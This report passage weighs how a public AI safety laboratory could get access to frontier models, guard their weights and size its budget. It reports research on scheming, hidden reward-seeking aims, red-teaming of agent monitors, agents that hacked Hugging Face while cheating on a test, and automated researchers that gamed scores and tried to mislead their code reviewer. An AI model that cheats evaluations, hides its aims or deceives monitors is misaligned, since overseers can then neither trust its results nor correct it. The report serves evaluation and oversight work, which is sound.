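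A laboratory with a model's weights and activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes an input) can do full white-box research. Its staff can look for internal signals that the model is lying or holding back, alter them, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This level of access also carries the greatest risk of theft. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, may soon do so. Its researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

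Training data and intermediate versions help researchers find out how a model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend), has argued in detail for this access. It expects that scheming may appear partway through training and then seem to disappear, either because training removed it or because the model learned to hide it. A test of the finished model might not distinguish these possibilities.

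MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which Apollo fine-tuned intermediate versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40 percent of the time, and a later version 87 percent. This suggests that a model's tendencies can change a great deal during training, and a laboratory that sees only the last version would miss such changes. The training run included no safety training, so the result does not establish that the o3 on sale would behave the same way.

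Developers guard their training data because a competitor could copy the methods they use to select and produce it. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no frontier company that gave evaluators more than an outline of this data. OpenAI has since agreed to show Apollo some of its data.

At the deepest level of access, evaluators talk to employees, read internal documents and study how the company uses its own models. They need this to assess dangers that may never reach a customer, such as an agent that sabotages the research it is doing for its developer. METR has twice had someone spend three weeks attacking the systems that monitor agents inside a company, first at Anthropic and then, with a researcher from Redwood Research, at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses. Developers can also give evaluators access to records of how customers use a model. Anthropic's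 *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which METR and groups at Stanford and Oxford studied such records through a tool that protects users' privacy.

Computer filters cannot control what people remember, so an evaluator who learns how one company solved a training problem may unintentionally pass the idea on to the next. METR, which serves several developers, sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even among its own staff, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). A public laboratory would need a similar system from its first day.

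### Evidence that deeper access helps

Researchers were already debating in 2024 how much a tester can learn about a model without seeing inside it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit, on the grounds that an AI system is easy to question repeatedly and its answers are evidence about the system itself rather than its paperwork. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need more. The two positions are compatible, but a laboratory can't learn from either how much more it would find with access to the weights.

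Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment on this question. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second program that scores the first model's answers. Reward models have quirks, which lead them to give higher scores for features that don't make an answer better. The researchers taught a model about a list of these quirks by including made-up documents in its training data, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit quirks that were only described in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from the reward model.

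Four teams investigated a model that had an aim they did not know about. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim. The fourth could only question the model through an interface and did not find it.

This is good evidence that deep access can work, but weaker evidence that shallow access can't. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, the team with the least access would still have had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. That team might also have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams had both weights and training data, so the comparison does not show which helped more. This matters to a laboratory because a developer might agree to give it one and refuse the other.

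The hidden aim was also artificial. The researchers had put documents about the quirks into the training data, where a team could find them by searching. A harmful aim that developed by accident might leave no such obvious evidence there. The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise, while an evaluator of a commercial model usually doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

A public laboratory could run a better version of this experiment. It could prepare several models, leave some without a hidden aim to measure false alarms, and randomly assign 20 teams to different levels of access. If eight of ten teams with full access found the aim and only three of ten with an interface did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of full access less than 4 percent of the time. The laboratory could use open-weight models without any developer's permission,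 and the results would make its case for the access it wants much stronger.

### Where the researchers would work

Once a developer agrees to grant access, it and the laboratory have to decide where the model will be. The laboratory's researchers can work on the developer's premises or connect remotely to a secure environment that the developer hosts, or the developer can send the weights to the laboratory.

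Working on the developer's premises adds the least risk of theft, because the model stays where it is. Researchers can also ask the engineers what a confusing record means, which is particularly useful after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk first planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the incident (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, 2026). OpenAI invited them back twice because the earlier data had limitations. According to MINT Research, in six days they used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated on a message board.

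However, the scope the independent investigators had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run and that the training had then reinforced it. This may be the finding that other developers most need to understand.

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, reports that the companies and evaluators have also discussed having employees observe evaluators working on a company's premises, and preventing an evaluator at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would protect trade secrets but make it very hard for a shared laboratory to compare rival models. Applying it to the whole laboratory would defeat the purpose of sharing one, but if it applied only to individuals, the laboratory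 could assign a separate team to each developer and have a small central group compare their results.

A remote environment lets researchers stay at the laboratory. In the simplest version, the developer adds functions to its usual interface so that researchers can fine-tune the model or read some activations but cannot download the weights. Toby Shevlane wrote about this approach, called structured access, in 2022. Working remotely is faster than sending people to each company, and one researcher can work with several models on the same day. But the developer can see every experiment, including test questions that the laboratory wants to keep secret.

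A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read, can solve this problem. In the summer of 2026 AVERI, an institute that develops methods of auditing AI companies, used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google the questions or holding the model's weights. According to MINT Research, Google and AVERI first approved the code that the enclave would run. Google then supplied encrypted weights and AVERI supplied encrypted questions, and the hardware confirmed that it was running the approved code. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

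Approving the code was the hardest part, because some of it was secret too. The designers divided each program into small pieces, hid the ones that contained trade secrets, and restricted those pieces to a list of permitted operations, none of which could send anything over a network. An evaluator could then approve the hidden pieces without reading them, knowing that they could not leak the questions.

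In practice, this check did not cover some of Google's code, and AVERI accepted that. Google's own services also verified the hardware's report, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The test used a small model on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many chips. The enclave should add less than 5 percent to the computing cost, but lawyers and code reviewers had to do a lot of work.

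This approach would suit a laboratory that wants to run one secret test on five companies' models. The laboratory would prepare the test once, send it to an enclave at each developer, and compare the results. The approach is much less suitable for interpretability research, where a researcher may want to try a dozen ideas in an afternoon and cannot wait for a lawyer to approve each one.

Sending the weights to the laboratory gives researchers the most freedom. They can examine rival models side by side, repeat an experiment without asking, and follow up an odd result without telling the developer. But they need more than the weights to run a closed model. Google's team found that running even Flash-Lite entirely on open-source components was too large a task. A laboratory would therefore need each company's private software, and probably its engineers' help to keep it working. It would also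 have to repeat the transfer for each new version, and might spend months getting a model to work just as the developer replaced it.

### Guarding several companies' weights

Each extra copy of a model increases the risk of theft. Suppose that each of five developers has a 2 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and that the laboratory has the same chance of a break-in that exposes everything it holds. If these risks are independent, the chance that a particular model is stolen rises from 2 percent to almost 4 percent.

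The chance of losing all five models rises far more. Without the laboratory, a thief would need five successful break-ins, with a probability of 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. With a laboratory only as secure as each developer, one break-in is enough, so the probability is at least 2 percent. The first figure is too low, since a government that can break into one company can probably break into others. But even a laboratory ten times as secure as the developers would have a 0.2 percent chance each year of losing all five models at once. Attackers would also put more effort into a target that held all five.

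Attackers already target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that somebody had stolen one of its keys for using public models, and that attackers had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A body that held model weights would be a far more valuable target.

The laboratory would need to be at least as secure as the developers themselves, who take considerable precautions. Anthropic, for example, said in October 2024 that it would start sweeping its offices for hidden listening devices, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The laboratory should also keep each developer's weights in a separate vault, with different staff, passwords and hardware, so that one break-in exposes only one model. No employee should be able to open a vault alone.

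A limit on outgoing data would also help. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the vault's only connection can send no more than one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 1,000 days to copy the model through it. Researchers mostly need to take out charts, scores and short transcripts, so this would rarely hinder them. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out a disk, and a thief could still collect enough of a model's answers to build a cheaper imitation.

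The laboratory could avoid much of this risk by using older models for interpretability work where it can, as Ho and colleagues suggest. It could develop a method on an open-weight model or on a closed one that its developer has withdrawn. Open models have recently matched closed ones at cyber tasks within four to seven months, so the weights of a closed model more than a year old would probably add little to what attackers can already download. The weights might still contain commercial secrets, so some developers would refuse to share them.

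The laboratory could not answer every question by studying older models. A newer model may be better at recognising when it is being tested, for instance, and a method for detecting lies may fail on a model that lies more skilfully. The laboratory would therefore have to check its finished methods on current models, but it could do so at the developer's site in days instead of holding the weights for years. A sensible starting plan would choose the type of access to suit each task.

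| Work | Access it needs | Where to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same test on rival models | Unreleased versions without safeguards | A secure environment at each developer |
| Inventing interpretability methods | Weights and activations | The laboratory, using open or older models |
| Checking a method on a current model | Weights and activations, for a few days | The developer's premises |
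| Investigating an incident | Transcripts, training records and staff | The developer's premises |
| Studying whether tests predict later incidents | Old versions and records of failures | Remote access to the models, with the records at the laboratory |

### Outside evaluators with employee-like access

Outsiders' deepest access to frontier companies comes from promises made in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. The two companies have since carried out these promises quite differently.

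Anthropic began by giving access to METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story of 15 October, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

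METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators on the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators on the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. A public laboratory should ask for the highest tier's terms, but METR got them after years of working with Anthropic, and a new laboratory might well have to start on a lower tier.

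OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, describes the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether the company's models could covertly work against it and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained with rewards for good results. Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot tell the public what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

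These projects could be very useful, but they fall far short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which an employee with bad news about the company is unlikely to want. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

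Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders. All three consider the new terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator. No access agreement can fully correct for this, but a promise not to punish staff who answer evaluators' questions would help.

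In both cases, the company chose its evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, but banks do not choose their inspectors. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the criteria in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, under which evaluators should not own shares in the developer or receive funding from it. A group of evaluators has also argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

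An evaluator with close access to a company can still criticise it. METR had access to non-public material when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems doing AI research. METR's public *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access later that year. This is only one case, though, and METR does not depend on Anthropic's fees.

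Miles Brundage, who now runs AVERI, has suggested that companies could pay for audits without choosing the auditor. A public laboratory would be even more independent of the companies, since taxpayers would fund it and the government would appoint its leaders. It could also compare companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that auditors who work with several developers can recognise patterns and spread good practices. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to let its embedded evaluators combine what they learn at both companies, so a laboratory would have to negotiate for that permission.

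### What an access agreement should contain

Most disputes between evaluators and companies have been about terms they could have settled before the work began. A laboratory that serves five developers should offer them all the same standard agreement, which would save negotiating time and reassure each company that its rivals were not getting an easier test.

The agreement should first set the timing of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, testers can run their existing tests but have little chance to design new ones or to discover that a poor score came from a fault in their own software. The 20 days should start when the model works with the laboratory's tests, rather than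 when the developer provides login details. For research, access should last months, and after an incident it should continue until the investigators have the data they need.

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the agreement must also specify which version the laboratory will test. The developer should provide copies with and without safeguards, and should not be able to alter them during testing. If the released model differs, the developer should describe the changes and let the laboratory repeat its most important tests. Otherwise, a company could advertise the laboratory's tests even though customers were using a different version.

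The developer and the laboratory both need rules about logs. A developer has good reason to record who used its systems and what they copied, but it should not read the laboratory's secret test questions or train models on them. In some cases OpenAI has agreed to retain none of the data from outside tests. The laboratory needs complete transcripts of its own tests and, when it investigates an incident, the developer's original records instead of a selection. It should be able to state in its report which records it requested but did not receive.

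The right to publish is likely to be the hardest clause to negotiate. In 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts required testers to get written approval before publishing, and treated the outputs of unreleased models, and anything testers discovered by using them, as confidential. A tester who found a serious danger before release could not legally warn the public without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports, and its agreement with Apollo is less restrictive. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

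A public laboratory should insist on at least that much. The agreement could list the kinds of information that the developer may remove, such as architecture or instructions for an attack, and give it two weeks to object before the laboratory publishes. If they disagree about a redaction, a referee both sides accepted in advance could read the disputed passage and decide. The laboratory also needs permission to warn the government about an urgent danger without waiting for the two weeks to end. Under Apollo's agreement, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. A public laboratory should copy this term and add a deadline, so that the company cannot avoid the question by never replying.

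When a laboratory has several clients, the agreement should also let its staff use general lessons from one company at another, while protecting the details. For example, every developer needs to know that models trained in a certain way tend to hide errors, but the exact recipe that produced the problem belongs to the company. The same referee could also settle cases where the boundary is unclear.

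Finally, the agreement should state what happens if a developer refuses access. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that OpenAI can limit Apollo's access for security or technical reasons or to protect intellectual property, grounds broad enough to cover almost any refusal. An agreement could require a senior executive to give the reason in writing within a few days and to offer another way of answering the question, such as running the laboratory's test under supervision. If that fails, the laboratory should publish that the company refused its request and record the result as unknown. A developer should not be able to end the agreement to suppress completed work. Unless a law compels access, publicity is the main penalty a laboratory can impose, and it will have most effect when the other four developers have granted access.

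## Sizing the compute, staff and budget

Actual and proposed annual budgets for this kind of institution differ by a factor of more than a thousand. CAISSI gets about $10 million a year, while the Centre for Future Generations proposes at least €10 billion a year for its CERN for AI. Most of the difference is the cost of computing power, or compute, and arises when planners decide that the laboratory will train its own frontier models.

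A laboratory that does not train large models still needs compute to test finished models, study their internals, fine-tune them and train small models for experiments. The costs of these jobs differ so much that it makes sense to price each one separately.

### How many test runs are enough

The cost of a test depends on how many times the laboratory must repeat it before chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the result. In UK AISI's simulated network attack, one model succeeded in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 37 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 percent.

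To plan a better comparison, the laboratory has to choose the gap it wants to be able to detect. If the true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their average is *p̄*, each model needs about this many runs:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For true rates of 60 and 30 percent, the laboratory needs about 42 runs for each model, or nearly 50 if it analyses the results with Fisher's more cautious test. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more runs. Telling 60 percent from 50 percent, for example, takes about 390 for each model.

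Five models make ten pairs, and each pair compared adds a chance of a false alarm. If the laboratory allows a false-alarm chance of only 0.5 percent per pair, it needs about 72 runs per model, or 360 in all, to tell a 60 percent rate from a 30 percent rate. If a run costs $500 in compute, the comparison costs $180,000, and ten such tests cost $1.8 million. If the laboratory raises the agents' compute cap tenfold to avoid underestimating them, and the agents use all of it, the ten tests cost $18 million, nearly twice CAISSI's annual budget.

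The laboratory can economise by recording how many of the attack's 32 steps an agent completed, which is more informative than whether it finished. It can also reserve the high caps for models that come close to succeeding under the low ones.

### Studying, altering and training models

For the other kinds of work, the main expense is accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing. In November 2026 the median price of a reserved Nvidia H100, a common accelerator, was $3.26 an hour, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

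To study a model's internals, researchers have to keep a copy of it running. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-weight model with a terabyte of weights needs 13 of them to hold the weights, and 16 leave some memory for running the model. One copy costs about $460,000 a year at the reserved price. Ten research teams with a copy each would need 160 accelerators, at about $4.6 million a year. Some interpretability methods cost more because they involve training a second model on the first one's activations.

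Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model, because the training software keeps several extra numbers for every weight. Ordinary methods use about 16 bytes per weight in total. A trillion-weight model would need about 200 H100s, which cost $110,000 a week. Cheaper methods train only a small add-on to the model, but they may not bring out every capability that a well-funded attacker could.

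Scientists can use small research models to change one thing and observe the effect. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. A model with seven billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²² operations. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training takes about 41,000 accelerator-hours and costs $133,000. For $1.3 million, a laboratory could train ten such models that differ only in one component of their training data, without needing any developer's permission.

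Training frontier models takes far more compute. *CERN for AI*, an earlier paper by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from the Centre for Future Generations, puts GPT-4's training at about 10²⁵ operations. On the same assumptions, 5,000 H100s could repeat that run in 58 days for about $23 million. A run a hundred times larger would take the same machines 16 years and cost $2.3 billion. Juijn and colleagues expected that clusters planned for 2028 to 2030 could train models with 10,000 to 100,000 times GPT-4's compute.

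Most proposals stop short of having the laboratory train its own models, because the expense would recur with each generation and the laboratory would become a rival of the companies it serves. Training them would also add little to most of the research, which can use models that others have trained.

### What the money buys today

Renting 5,000 accelerators for a year, or 43.8 million accelerator-hours, would cost about $110 million at an assumed $2.50 an hour. At that price, $10 million would rent about 457 accelerators for a year. The assumed price is in line with the H100 contract prices of $2.10 to $2.70 an hour that SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists for April 2026.

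By November it was too low. At Sarı's median prices, the bill and the number of accelerators look like this:

| Accelerator and terms | Price per hour | 5,000 for a year | Number that $10 million buys for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $2.50 | $110 million | 457 |
| H100, reserved | $3.26 | $143 million | 350 |
| H100, on demand | $3.92 | $172 million | 291 |
| B300, on demand | $9.32 | $408 million | 122 |

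The B300 is newer than the H100 and does more work in an hour, so an experiment may cost no more on the B300. This depends on the task, so a laboratory should time its own experiments on both chips before signing a contract.

Prices also change faster than public budgets. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg story, cites a different index, in which the price of renting a B300 rose from $4.55 an hour in late November 2025 to $7.19 a year later. A laboratory with a fixed budget could then have rented 37 percent fewer B300s. The price had fallen 7 percent in the last few weeks of that period, after new American export rules left Asian data centres with capacity they had expected to rent to Chinese companies.

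Posted prices may also understate actual costs. Sarı gives a median of $4.61 for the H200, a chip between the H100 and the B300. But Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, a second-hand account of an analysts' report, cites a trading firm that reported actual transactions at $6.53. Only 30 percent of H100 listings and 10 percent of B300 listings in Sarı's index had confirmed availability. A laboratory would do well to reserve the accelerators it uses constantly and leave about a third of its compute budget uncommitted.

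Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia accelerators, is close in size to the example. It serves researchers in many fields, so a safety laboratory would get only a share. Even a tenth of the machine would be worth more than $15 million a year at the reserved H100 price, and it would protect the laboratory from swings in the rental market. However, a shared machine is poorly suited to holding a developer's weights and would be better for work on open models.

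A leading company has far more compute. Sen reports that Anthropic has been renting about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX, roughly nine times as many accelerators as Isambard-AI has, and plans to let that lease lapse. Its other commitments to SpaceX should reach $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. At that rate, $10 million would last less than two and a half hours. Much of this compute serves customers or trains commercial models, so a laboratory does not need to match it, but it does need enough to repeat the experiments that a company's own safety researchers run.

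### The National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* gives more detail than most proposals about how the US government could staff and pay for this work. Under its plan, the Commerce Department would sponsor another FFRDC, the type of government-funded center that an outside organisation runs, and call it the National AI Laboratory, or NAIL. The laboratory would improve scientific understanding of AI, especially how to measure what models can do. It would also help the United States lead on international standards and promote American AI products abroad, find and reduce security risks, and supply expertise for export controls. Its staff would do long-term research on interpretability, robustness and control, test new models regularly, and respond quickly to urgent developments.

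Much of this suits a public safety laboratory, but the export work does not. NAIL would help determine whether a model's capabilities warrant export controls. A developer that let NAIL examine an unreleased model could lose its foreign customers as a result, so it would have reason to reveal as little as possible. Commerce could avoid this problem by giving the export work to a separate office with no access to what developers share in confidence.

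The Federation describes two possible sizes. The small option, called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge, would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. That is about the scale of the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, the only such center Commerce now sponsors. The Testbed could not cover all of NAIL's tasks, but it could start sooner and show whether the idea works.

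The Federation compares the full option to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year. The comparison is useful for overall scale but misleading about how to divide the money. The Institute's budget comes to $186,000 per employee, which has to cover buildings and equipment as well as pay. According to the Federation, new PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. The cap is a little under $200,000, so the new PhDs earn nearly $400,000 and the senior researchers about $1 million or more. A laboratory with the Institute's budget and headcount could hire few of these people and would have almost nothing left for compute, although the Federation expects testing and related experiments to need millions of dollars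 of compute a year.

### How an FFRDC works, and its faults

An outside organisation, often a university or a nonprofit, runs an FFRDC for its sponsoring agency and employs the staff, so civil service rules on hiring and pay do not apply to them. The California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA in this way. NASA decided to send a new rover to Mars, then assigned the laboratory to build and operate it. The Federation cites a panel of experts who thought the best sponsors set only "the what" and let the laboratory decide "the how".

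To create a center, Commerce would have to show that existing sources cannot meet its need and that the government has enough expertise to judge the work. It would also have to expect reasonably steady funding. The operator must work in the public interest, have no organisational conflict of interest and disclose the center's affairs to its sponsor. Commerce would publish at least three notices over 90 days, and the White House's procurement policy office would review the plan. The sponsoring agreement could last up to five years before it needed renewal.

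Recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up. The Commerce Department gave notice of its cybersecurity center in April 2013 and awarded the contract to the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit, in September 2014. A new laboratory would then have to recruit researchers and negotiate with developers, who would probably have replaced their best models by the time it opened.

Commerce might find two of the legal conditions harder to meet than the Federation suggests. The Federation relies on CAISSI, under its earlier name, for the expertise to judge the laboratory's work. That plan was more reasonable before CAISSI lost two directors in one year. The Federation also argues that no existing center can do the job, partly because the Software Engineering Institute serves the Defense Department. Yet the Federation's paper on the White House testing framework recommends the institute as an independent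 assessor of frontier models. Commerce could reply that checking a few classified tests is a smaller task than studying frontier models in general, but it would have to make that case.

The Federation acknowledges that the model has drawn criticism. The Department of Energy increased its oversight after concerns about how it managed its centers, and people then worried about micromanagement and lost flexibility. Critics have also complained that agencies renew contracts without much transparency or without properly considering alternatives, and that centers expand beyond their original missions.

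Automatic renewal would be especially risky for an AI laboratory, since a test that was useful when the agreement began could be worthless five years later. Before renewing, Commerce should publish an outside review of which of the laboratory's tools developers still use. The laboratory would also depend on its sponsor for its daily work, because an FFRDC takes on projects at the request of federal bodies. Commerce could guarantee perhaps a quarter of the budget for research that the laboratory's scientists choose. Otherwise a government could quietly end research it found awkward by ordering other work instead.

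### Finding and keeping staff

The civil service is the simplest employer for work that involves government secrets or official decisions. In the United States, its slow hiring and low pay cap make it hard to assemble a large research team, but Britain has assembled one at UK AISI.

An FFRDC can pay more if its sponsor provides the money. The Federation of American Scientists does not expect it to match the companies' salaries. It hopes that freedom to publish and to work on important problems will make up the difference, and points to industry researchers who have sought university posts at much lower salaries. But a university can offer more freedom than a laboratory that handles unreleased models. Researchers who leave a company in order to publish may be disappointed if every paper has to go through a developer for redaction.

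A university could host the laboratory itself, or run it as an FFRDC. The university would bring students, experts in other fields and a tradition of open criticism. But a campus open to visitors from around the world is better suited to research on open models than to guarding closed ones. The laboratory would probably need a separate secure site. Doctoral students would also do much of the work, and they leave when they finish their degrees.

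Secondments, in which a developer lends an employee for a year or so, give a laboratory hard-to-hire people who know how companies train models now. These employees return to their companies with the laboratory's tools and the knowledge to use them. But somebody who expects to return to OpenAI is badly placed to judge OpenAI's models, and Anthropic would not want that person near its own. Seconded staff should therefore work on shared software, open models and new methods, while permanent staff compare the developers' models. The laboratory should pay seconded employees' salaries during the secondment and limit how many come from any one developer, so that no company can cripple a project by recalling its people.

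Owning shares in a developer creates a similar conflict of interest for permanent staff. A researcher who used to work at a frontier developer might still hold $2 million of its stock. If her findings delay a release and the price falls by 5 percent, she loses $100,000, about half a year's pay at the federal salary cap. US criminal law bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. It doesn't cover FFRDC staff, who work for a contractor, so the sponsoring agreement would have to impose an equivalent rule.

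The simplest rule is to require new recruits to sell their shares in AI developers. That is easier for shares in Anthropic, which now trades on Nasdaq, than for shares in a private company, which may have few buyers. If a researcher can't sell, the laboratory could keep her off any work that affects that developer or its direct rivals, since a finding that harms a rival can raise the value of her shares. That may leave her little to do except research on open models. Staff who leave may know several companies' secrets. A paid break of six months before they join a developer would make those secrets less valuable, but it would also make the laboratory a less attractive employer.

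The operator of an FFRDC has to meet the same standard as its staff. The Federation suggests that nonprofits devoted to AI measurement could run NAIL. A nonprofit that accepts free computing credits from developers, as some evaluators do, would have to give them up.

Few employees would need security clearances. The Federation expects that researchers can do much of the work without classified information, and that some will need clearance for particular tasks, such as checking whether a model could reveal specific secrets. Clearance can take many months and normally excludes foreign citizens, who make up much of the AI research workforce. A laboratory could have a small cleared group for nuclear, biological and cyber tests, with at least two people in each subject to check each other's work, and let everyone else start immediately.

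### Whether AI systems can replace researchers

If AI agents could do the work of scarce researchers, a laboratory could spend less on salaries and more on compute. The best evidence for this comes from an Anthropic paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents tried to fix ten known faults in small open-weight models. The faults were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, hiding uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wanted.

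The agents worked on one fault at a time. Four first surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method and described it in a short paper before any results were available. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected it if it used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one H200. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could build on it.

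The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that changed nothing scored 0, and one that removed the fault entirely scored 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores on three to five benchmarks. This mean falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The scoring program disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

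According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score on each fault. The leading method for each fault also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods chosen with the help of that benchmark still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a further test with Petri, an automated auditing tool, they also reduced the faults in almost all of the simulated conversations.

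Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results.

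The comparison overstates the agents' advantage. On deception, Anthropic's summary reports that the agents' best methods closed 85 percent of the gap, while human methods closed 20 percent on average. But it also reports that the best agent method performed only 20 percent better than the best human one. The people could not test an idea and revise it, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts. Some of those attempts will have scored well by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their measured scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as evidence for dividing the work, with agents finding promising methods and people refining them.

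The agents also cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their code. None of these attempts became a reported method. However, the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed problems that the agents had also missed or had hidden well.

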